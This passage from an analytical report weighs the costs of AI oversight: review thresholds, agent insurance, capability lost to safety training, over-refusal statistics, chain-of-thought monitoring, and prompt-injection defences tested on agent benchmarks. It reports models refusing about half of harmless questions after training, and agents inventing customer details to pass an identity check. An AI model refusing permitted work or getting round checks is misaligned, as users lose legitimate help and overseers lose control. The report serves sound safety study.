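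Reviewers may also catch less as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then decline. On one example curve, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and later falls towards 50%. If a reviewer's catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, the threshold for a $2 review would rise from 1 in 23,750 to 1 in 12,500.

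Each review can also make later reviews worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If this reviewer has just reached the limit and still has 30 actions to check, each with an expected loss of $10, one additional review lowers the catch rate for all 30 by two points, which costs 30 × 2% × $10 = $6. This raises the additional review's total cost from $2 to $8 and its threshold from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 6,250.

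Turan tested this model on 125 actions by coding agents. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and the simulated reviewer saw only those that scored above a cut-off. A dangerous action could get through if it scored too low to be sent for review or if the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
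|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, so the finding that reviewing everything is less safe follows from the assumption that reviewers get tired. The safest shares of actions to review are also high because Turan chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Those labels are debatable, since an AI model that judged the same actions in three roles called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

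Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary work than in such a test, so a firm has to lower its risk estimates, and Elkan gives a formula for doing so. Suppose a detector calibrated on Turan's mix of actions gives a command a 50% chance of being harmful. In a workplace where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected chance is about 1 in 20,000, provided that harmful and harmless actions each look the same as they did in the test. A firm that skipped the correction would block the command outright, even though the corrected risk barely justifies a $2 review.

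Review also causes delay. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social networks. Facebook, for example, had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss avoided is greater than the expected loss from delaying other posts, which they estimate from the number already waiting. The threshold rises when the queue is long and falls when reviewers are free, whereas a fixed threshold leaves reviewers idle in quiet periods and overloads them in busy ones.

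For example, suppose a review takes two minutes, five other agents wait for it, and each idle minute costs $1. The review then costs $12 instead of $2. With a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions, the threshold rises from 1 in 22,250 to about 1 in 3,700.

Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers are always right, so their model leaves out the effect of fatigue. A higher threshold also lets more harm through just when the agents are busiest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the firm has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. When the possible loss is large, this seems better than raising the threshold.

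A firm has reason to review more actions when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers actions that all carry the same expected harm. If errors do not spread, the firm should review everything when that harm exceeds the review cost, and otherwise nothing. But if one unreviewed error makes others more harmful, reviewing some actions can save money even when the harm per action is below the review cost. In an example where the harm is a third of the review cost, the firm should review 22% of actions. The saving is small. If a review costs $2, the firm's costs are $1.48 per action, compared with $1.52 if it reviews nothing.

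### When one loss would be ruinous

The review threshold is based on expected value, so it treats a ruinous loss as just a large one. For the earlier firm with $10 million of capital, whose agents could cause a $12 million failure, the threshold is 1 in 5.34 million if a review costs $2 and the reviewer catches 89% of failures. If the agents took 5 million actions a year, each with a risk just below that threshold, the firm would review none of them and would have a 61% chance of ruin within the year. Adding the $30 million of future business to the cost of a failure lowers the threshold to 1 in 18.7 million, but the firm could still review nothing and face a 23% annual chance of ruin.

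Reviewing every action would cost $10 million a year, as much as the firm's capital, and the reviewer would still miss 11% of harmful actions. To keep the annual chance of ruin to 0.1%, the chance of harm per action would have to be below 1 in 550 million, which no firm could verify.

A firm in this position needs to reduce the number of actions that could ruin it. It could use a sandbox or narrower permissions so that only 1,000 of the 5 million actions could cause such a loss. Even if an engineer's thorough review cost $80, reviewing all 1,000 would cost only $80,000 a year.

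### Setting the threshold from possible insurance claims

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar threshold to insurance for AI agents in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They price a single run of an agent on one task for one customer, using the trace (the record of the agent's actions). They argue that insurers cannot set a price from the model's name alone, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial one. Their method covers only agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because otherwise an insurer has no comparable past runs from which to estimate the risk.

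Software scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, when it occurs in the task, how uncertain the agent is and how clearly the logs would tie a loss to the agent. The irreversibility score multiplies the others. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for a permanent deletion. The software combines the scores for the whole run with the customer's assets and contract terms to estimate the expected insurance claim.

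Xu and colleagues then show that the cheapest rule is to intervene whenever the expected reduction in claims is at least the extra cost of intervening. For a review, this is the threshold derived above, with claims in place of losses. Claims exclude the deductible and any loss above the policy limit, so the two thresholds can differ. Under the paper's default terms, a customer with $35,000 of assets has a limit of $28,000. If an action could cost that customer $50,000, a perfect $80 review would be worthwhile for the customer if the risk of that loss exceeds 1 in 625, but for the insurer only if it exceeds 1 in 350.

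In one worked example, an agent reads files, edits some code and then tries to make an irreversible change to a live database. The estimated chance of failure is 4.7% during the reading, 5.9% after the edit and 22.6% at the database change. An alert requires both a risk above 15% and a largely irreversible action, so the agent stops only at the database change.

The main test used 1,000 recorded runs from SWE-smith, a collection of work by coding agents. It compared this approach, which the researchers call trace control, with two alternatives. One stopped every deletion, database change or financial action, and the other followed the recommendations of a panel of AI reviewers.

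| Policy | Runs stopped for review | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every action of a dangerous type | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| AI panel | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Trace control | 18.8% | $3,069 |

Trace control reduced the 95% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72%. It matched the panel's result with little more than a third as many reviews. But the test favours trace control, because the rules that decide when it intervenes also supply the losses used to score it, and the panel did not see those figures. The test also used recorded runs, so the researchers had to assume how much loss each review would prevent.

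The underlying risk signal is fairly weak. On 5,000 coding runs, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a failed coding task is not necessarily harmful. The method also gives reading files a score of zero, so, like the reserve budget described earlier, it does not account for an agent's access to confidential data. When the researchers sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents by type of loss, 93% involved exposure of private or secret information.

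### Accurate premiums and insurer solvency

Xu and colleagues also tested their prices on 25,000 simulated runs. When an insurer charged every customer of a model the same premium, its average pricing error was $17,700 per run. Basing the premium on the trace and the customer's circumstances reduced the error to $569. It also ended a subsidy in which low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run and would have had good reason to leave.

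More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium moves a loss from the customer to the insurer without changing the damage the agent does. Losses fell only when the insurer used the same information to stop actions before they ran.

Accurate pricing did not keep the insurer solvent either. Xu and colleagues counted an insurer as solvent if one period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs. When premiums made little allowance for extreme losses, the insurer was solvent in fewer than 5% of simulations. They then set premiums at 105% of expected losses plus a share of the 95% expected shortfall. The insurer was solvent in 23.8% of simulations when that share was 30%, and in 79.8% when it was 100%. The higher premiums also drove customers away. Real insurers have capital and reinsurance, which the simulations left out, so they would fail less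 often than these figures suggest.

Signing up more customers does not remove an insurer's risk if one fault can affect them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update costs every customer $50,000. If that happened, an insurer with 100,000 customers would owe $5 billion at once. Xu and colleagues prove that if a large insurer's assets per customer are below the average claim in such a year, it is at least as likely to fail as the shared fault is to occur. They conclude that private insurers can cover ordinary agent failures, but that shared ones need policy limits, reinsurance or government support.

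All the dollar amounts in these tests are rough because there are no closed insurance claims for agents yet to measure losses from. Xu and colleagues built the amounts from scenarios and compared them with 31 public incidents, which range from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot's advice to a cyberattack on a payment company that was projected to cost $2.3 billion. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but that review checked whether the labels were reasonable and could not confirm the size of the losses. The researchers therefore present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as insurance rates. A firm that used these amounts to set its own review threshold would carry over any error in them. If the assumed loss were ten times too high, the firm would start reviewing actions at a tenth of the risk that justified the cost of a review.

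## How much capability does safety training cost?

Review thresholds, spending caps and reserve budgets limit an agent from outside. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Since 2021, researchers have been measuring how this training affects a model's capability, and their results range from a slight gain to the loss of two thirds of its accuracy. Much of that variation comes from how the training was done.

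### Early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) brought the idea of an alignment tax into experimental work by testing whether steering a language model towards being helpful, honest and harmless made it worse at other tasks. Their interventions were mild, such as a prompt containing examples of good behaviour, and large models lost no performance.

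In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on human preferences made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They had people compare the model's answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and then trained the first to produce answers that the second scored highly. People preferred the new model's answers to the original's. The researchers recovered much of the lost test performance by mixing in more of the model's original training to preserve its earlier abilities.

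Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, found that after safety training, their small models did worse on standard tests than before, while their two largest did as well or better.

Lin and colleagues (2024) plotted the trade-off between task performance and alignment score as a curve. They got the best results by averaging a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from before and after alignment. Young (2026) reports in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that Lin and colleagues also tried mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions at each layer.

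### Reasoning models lose more

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each model with five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every harmful question is followed by the same short piece of reasoning and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds.

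The researchers measured harmfulness by asking each model 1,000 harmful questions and having another AI model judge the answers. They tested reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500).

| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
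| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's scores by 10.0 points on AIME24, 7.1 on GPQA and 4.2 on MATH500. DirectRefusal lowered them by 26.7, 23.2 and 42.8 points, more than the reasoning training had raised them. With SafeChain, average accuracy fell by 0.24 points for each point of reduction in the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal made that rate much lower than SafeChain did, but average accuracy fell by another 0.79 points for each further point of reduction.

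On GPQA, the only reasoning test reported for all three models, DirectRefusal lowered the scores of the other two, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, by about 15 points each. It cut the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% for DeepSeek32B and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO32B. SafeChain made LIMO32B worse on both measures, lowering its GPQA score by 8.1 points and raising its share of harmful answers slightly, to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B lost only 1.0 point with SafeChain, but 42.1% of its answers were still harmful.

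The safety training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end processors, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

### Putting the examples in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little capability because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning. The examples may have resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They argue that training a model on examples from another source reduces its capability by pulling it away from its own way of reasoning.

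Their method, DGR, asks the model to restate each example's reasoning in its own words, then the answer. Software checks each rewrite and restores the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the task instead of doing it. The model then trains on the rewritten examples in the usual way.

| Model and safety data | Accuracy before | After ordinary training | After training with DGR | Share of the loss removed |
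|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 61% |

Between 8 and 16 points of the loss remained. DGR also reduced safety slightly on DirectRefusal. On a test that included disguised harmful requests, the smaller model responded safely 98.8% of the time with ordinary training and 91.2% with DGR, while the larger model did so 91.6% of the time with ordinary training and 82.0% with DGR.

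The explanation has some direct support. When Xie and colleagues held the number of examples at 600 and raised the share that was rewritten from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The model's answers to mathematics problems also moved closer to those it gave before safety training. But rewriting also changes the length and variety of the examples, so the match in style may not fully explain the results.

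In one test, safety training did not reduce accuracy. The researchers froze the smaller model's weights and trained only a small set of additional ones. With DGR, the model's average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and its accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2%. Oddly, the same training on the original examples did not change the safety score at all, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

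### Removing the conflict from each update

Other researchers keep the same examples but change how the model learns from them. Training makes many small updates to the model's weights, and an update that improves safety may disturb something the model uses for mathematics.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run general tasks through the model and record the internal signals that reach each layer. They then find the directions that those signals hardly use, and strip every safety update of anything outside those directions. If *W* is a layer's weights, *K* the recorded signals and Δ the update, the filtering makes Δ*K* zero, so that

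(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*.

The layer therefore processes the recorded tasks approximately as it did before. The match isn't exact because the researchers have to count some slightly used directions as unused. Young reports that most capability scores fell by less than 1%, though scores in mathematics and coding fell by up to 2.67%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train safety and reasoning together. They begin by teaching the model to assess a request before answering, using 100 harmful prompts, and then select training problems of moderate difficulty. For each update, they calculate one direction that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning:

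corrected safety update = *s* − (*s*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*, whenever *s*·*r* is negative,

where *s* and *r* are the two directions and the dot measures how far they agree. If *s* is (3, −1) and *r* is (0, 1), the corrected update is (3, 0). The safety part then does no harm to reasoning for a very small step. Real steps are larger, so some harm can still build up, and the researchers prove a limit on it that shrinks with the step size.

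| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

SAVeR² avoided 83% of the capability loss seen with STAR-1 at 7 billion parameters and all of it at the other two sizes. It was also safer. At 7 billion parameters, its average safety score was 92.8%, compared with 82.8% for STAR-1 and 44.0% before any safety training.

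Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but the averages obscure a drop in the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The model scored 32.5% without the correction, so the correction recovered little of the loss. SAVeR² also trains the model on mathematics and code, which could mask some of the tax. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training.

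The method may also give the least protection to the skills most at risk from safety training, because it favours reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety updates. It does this to avoid weakening those updates too much.

### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Young proposes a geometric theory of why some skills suffer more than others. A model represents text as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The theory assumes that safety is one direction in this space, that each capability is another, and that training can move the point only a limited distance *B*. If the angle between safety and a capability is α, the most safety that training can gain for a capability change of *C* is

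safety gain = *C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *C*²).

At a right angle, the model can gain the full *B* of safety without losing any capability. At 120°, gaining *B* means losing 0.5*B* of capability. If the model must keep all its capability, it can gain only 0.87*B* of safety. Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, which is 0.25 at 120°.

Because the formula squares the cosine of the angle, the tax rate doesn't show whether the two goals conflict. The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but at 60° moving towards safety improves capability. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but in the formula safety and capability rise together at that angle, and the conflict is worst at 180°.

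The theory splits the total tax rate into two parts:

tax rate = irreducible part + (roughly) *m*/*d*.

The irreducible part comes from the data. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The accidental part arises because a model has more features than dimensions to store them in, so unrelated features overlap. *m* is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only in this way. If the irreducible part is 0.04 and *m* is 100, the tax rate is 0.14 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.05 in one of 10,000, and it cannot fall below 0.04. If *m* grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, because larger models learn more skills, the accidental part does not shrink.

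Young makes four predictions:

- Measuring the angles before safety training should show which skills will suffer most.
- As models grow, the tax on arithmetic and translation should shrink, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off.
- Averaging weights in different proportions at each layer should help most when the angles vary between layers.
- If a capability pulls two safety goals in opposite directions, holding it fixed should make them easier to achieve together.

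Young tests none of these, and nobody else appears to have either. The theory fits earlier results, including those of Huang and Niu, but Young does not count this as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would also fit those results.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) shows that capability loss can differ greatly between tasks. After preference training of one 4-billion-parameter model, performance on an extraction task stayed within five points of its starting level, while performance on a routing task got much worse. The study used artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart, so its results may not carry over to real safety training.

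Results on the effect of model size are mixed. In Xie and colleagues' tests, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 46.6 points on the three tests that both models took, and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26.3 points. Yet on GPQA the larger model lost more, 24.7 points to the smaller model's 14.1. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the loss from STAR-1 grew with model size, from 2.5 points to 4.0 and then 4.7. None of these researchers measured the angles, so the figures don't show whether Young is right. They do suggest that a developer should not count on size alone to prevent the loss of capability.

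### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its skill at mathematics and still become less useful by refusing too much. Researchers test for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Before safety training, Xie and colleagues' smaller model refused none of these questions. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half. With R1-ACT, which teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful before responding, it refused 19%.

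A model can learn to refuse with very little training. Ten examples raised one model's average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the resulting models also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless questions, so the ten examples evidently did much less to teach them which questions to refuse.

Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a similar problem. It refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the model's safety score by about three points. These tests consist of difficult cases, so refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use.

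Developers' own figures suggest over-refusal can be low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model, while still responding safely to harmful ones. Claude Fable 5 was more restrictive at first because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one outside evaluation, mostly science questions. In another evaluation, by the testing company Vals AI, the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

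The effect of such a switch on the score depends on how good the weaker model is. If Fable 5 would have got 70% of the switched tasks right and the weaker model got 50%, switching models on 8% of tasks would lower the overall score by 1.6 points. If every switch counted as a failure, the score would fall by 5.6 points.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing. The company therefore judged most of those switches avoidable, but counting switches doesn't measure whether harmful requests now get through more often.

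### Paying to keep reasoning readable

A chain of thought also lets a person or another AI model check for signs that a model is cheating or deceiving its user. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines "monitorability" as how well a monitor can predict such behaviour. In almost all of its tests, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers.

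OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes, ran each with varying amounts of reasoning, and compared combinations of size and reasoning that gave similar ability. A small model that reasons for longer can match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax", and uses the same term for a small loss of ability when the computing budget is fixed.

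OpenAI's announcement includes a chart of the trade-off but no typical figure for the tax. One could be calculated using Leike's method, which measures a performance tax in computing power. If the small model needs half as much computing per token but writes three times as many tokens, it uses 1.5 times as much in total, a tax of 50%. The customer may also wait longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results.

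The tax may vary by model and task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between how capable models are and how easy they are to monitor. For one model, the two rose together in coding but moved in opposite directions in mathematics. A firm can also save money by asking for more explanation only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions generally made its models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned little at first.

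### Which losses can better training remove?

A model can refuse to help someone make a nerve agent without being worse at algebra. When safety training makes a model worse at mathematics, the likely cause is crude training, and the results from DGR and SAVeR² support this. If a better method makes a model equally safe with less loss of capability, the extra loss was unnecessary. The smallest loss achieved so far is therefore an upper limit on the loss that safety requires, and for average reasoning ability that limit is already close to zero.

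Other losses of capability are intended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its limits on help with developing advanced language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. More precise detection could spare users with other aims, but Claude would still be less useful for developing those models, as Anthropic intends.

Biology falls somewhere in between. Suppose 10,000 people ask an identical question about a pathogen, and one of them means harm. A model that sees only the question must answer all of them or none, however well it is trained. If each legitimate answer is worth $10, refusing everyone costs $99,990 and is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. Checking who is asking could reduce this cost, but further safety training could not. A firm that uses agents for bookkeeping can therefore expect its share of the safety tax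 to fall as training improves, while models may keep refusing a vaccine developer's legitimate questions.

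## What do limits on an agent's permissions cost?

Limits on an agent's permissions leave the model's abilities intact but can stop it from using them. In controlled tests, limits have prevented agents from completing anywhere from almost none to all of the tasks they could otherwise complete, and some more than doubled the computing used. The limits that hampered agents most were not always the safest. Data on Claude Code suggests that asking a person to approve each action, a common limit, slows the work and still lets most dangerous commands through.

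### Agents built to resist hijacking

Many of the tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for it, with 97 tasks in simulated office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers count how many of the user's tasks an agent completes and how often the attacks succeed. The first results suggested that some defences might not make agents less useful. Several simple ones raised the number of completed tasks, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's request.

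Three stricter designs followed in 2025. CaMeL writes a fixed program from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so hidden instructions cannot change the steps. Progent has a language model write rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and ordinary software enforces them. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential actions that untrusted data could have influenced. A FIDES agent can still forward an email it hasn't read by referring to it by name, or have an isolated model summarise it.

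| Agent (using GPT-4o) | Tasks completed, average of the four settings | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules enforced | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES agent without the rules | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES agent with the rules enforced | 50% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack on both agents, but the FIDES agent completed more tasks under them. Of the 34 points it lost compared with the ordinary agent, 24 came from its unfamiliar way of handling data and only about 11 from the rules. The larger part shrinks with a better model. When both agents used o1, a stronger reasoning model, and no rules applied, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind. Part of the remaining loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES exists to prevent. FIDES was not optimised for computing use, and each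 question to the isolated model adds a step.

According to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it lowered the share of tasks completed by several percentage points and used 2.8 times the usual number of tokens.

*Progent* (2025) reports that its system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task completion. The system updates its rules as an agent works, and only 6% of the updates widened what the agent could do and so needed approval. In the main test, all of these were accepted automatically. When a security-conscious person reviewed them and the initial rules, no attacks succeeded. Approval can therefore add protection with little extra work if an organisation requires it only for the few changes that widen what an agent can do.

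In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compared their system with several others. SecureClaw keeps confidential data out of the agent's reach and carries out an action only if it exactly matches the request the policy software approved.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 70.1% | 31.5% |
| IPIGuard | 65.0% | 15.3% |
| Faramesh | 60.8% | 22.9% |
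| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 0.6% |
| DRIFT | 59.8% | 2.4% |

Faramesh and SecureClaw reduced the number of tasks completed by the same amount, but attacks on Faramesh succeeded about 36 times as often as attacks on SecureClaw. During attacks, SecureClaw completed more of the user's tasks than the unprotected agent, 56.6% to 47.2%. On these figures, SecureClaw would complete more tasks overall than the unprotected agent only if attackers targeted at least about half of them, so for most firms its value would lie in the harm it prevents.

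A guard that blocks more harmless work may stop fewer attacks. *CT0* (2026) tested two versions of an AI guard on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One version cut these figures to 13 tasks and 4 attacks, and the other to 22 tasks and 2 attacks. A filter that looked for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 runs under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

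### Larger losses on open-ended work

AgentDojo probably understates how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. In many real tasks, an agent learns what to do next only from what it reads along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) built 60 tasks of this kind, each with at least one helpful instruction in the outside material.

| Limit | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks |
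|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL could not complete any task because it fixes its steps in advance. It let no attacks through, but that has no value here because switching the agent off would have achieved the same. Progent's rules became less accurate as tasks grew longer, until they blocked nearly every useful tool. DRIFT also sets its limits from an initial plan but can adjust them. With DRIFT, GPT-4o completed more than half as many tasks as it did without limits, and fewer attacks got through than with Progent.

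The benchmark was designed to be difficult for agents that follow fixed plans, so a firm whose agents do routine work may lose much less. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the test does not cover limits that an agent could have satisfied by asking a quick question.

A limit can also make an agent less useful without making it safer against an attack that the model already resists. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted actions on the AgentDojo banking tasks with two 2026 models. Neither model fell for the attack without the list. With it, the share of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking fell from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

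In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic screening. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without screening, so screening had very few successful attacks to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent check in Codex, which OpenAI has since updated, reduced successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. The same type of limit can therefore reduce risk much more for one model than for another.

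### Coding agents under company security rules

Ordinary company security rules limit everything an agent does, even when no one is attacking it. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which involve technical work done by typing commands. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, limited network access to about 200 listed domains and made most of the file system read-only.

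Every agent solved a smaller share of tasks, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. Dividing total cost by the number of tasks solved combines both effects for the agents with the smallest and largest cost increases.

| Agent | Solved without limits | Solved under the strictest rules | Cost per solved task without limits | Cost per solved task under the strictest rules |
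|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $0.63 | $1.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $0.21 | $0.32 |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks of the 12 agents but had the largest cost increase. A firm choosing an agent would learn little about either effect from scores measured without limits.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the rules. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone reduced it to 66.9%, three quarters of the total drop. The network and file limits together lowered the rate by only another 1.8 points, though they also made the agents more expensive to run. A firm that already withholds administrator rights may therefore lose few further tasks by adding the network and file limits.

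The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the rules. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the rules broke that solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose 2.6-fold. Before applying a proposed rule to agents, firms can similarly check which of their routine procedures still run under it.

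The agents rarely gave up when the rules blocked them. In 200 runs that the researchers read closely, the agents usually rebuilt a missing tool from its source code or substituted other data. Across the whole test, most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. Nobody had told the agents about the rules, so agents that knew them might waste less effort. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the rules hurt performance, not how much protection each rule provides.

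Removing a tool may not reduce how many tasks an agent solves if it has another way to do the work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 hard tasks without its file-editing tools, and separately without the shell, which it uses to run commands. Each time, the number it solved was within one of its usual number. Removing the editing tools gives little protection, because the agent can edit files through the shell. Removing the shell restricts the agent much more, yet it still solved about as many tasks. A test with 45 tasks could still miss a drop of several percentage points in the success rate.

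### What happens after a block

Checking each action also takes computing power, and the agent has to find another route when the check blocks it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated airline and shop customers. A model checked each proposed action against the company's rules and returned any violation with criticism. Agents with this check used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without it. In some settings, the check rejected at least one action in 94% of runs. Yet in most settings, agents completed the task without breaking a rule in fewer than 5% of runs. After a block, they succeeded in at most 21% of runs, and in almost none of the more complex shopping tasks.

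Many agents got past the identity check by inventing a customer's details. The design made this easier by letting an agent's last proposal go ahead after three rejections. A firm block would have prevented more violations, but agents might not have completed more tasks. Both models were small, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the result as very low because nobody has replicated it. More capable agents may recover better from rejections. Anthropic found that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed.

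### When people approve without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. The high rate does not prove that they are careless, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject far more of the plans Claude shows them (39%). About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off entirely or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

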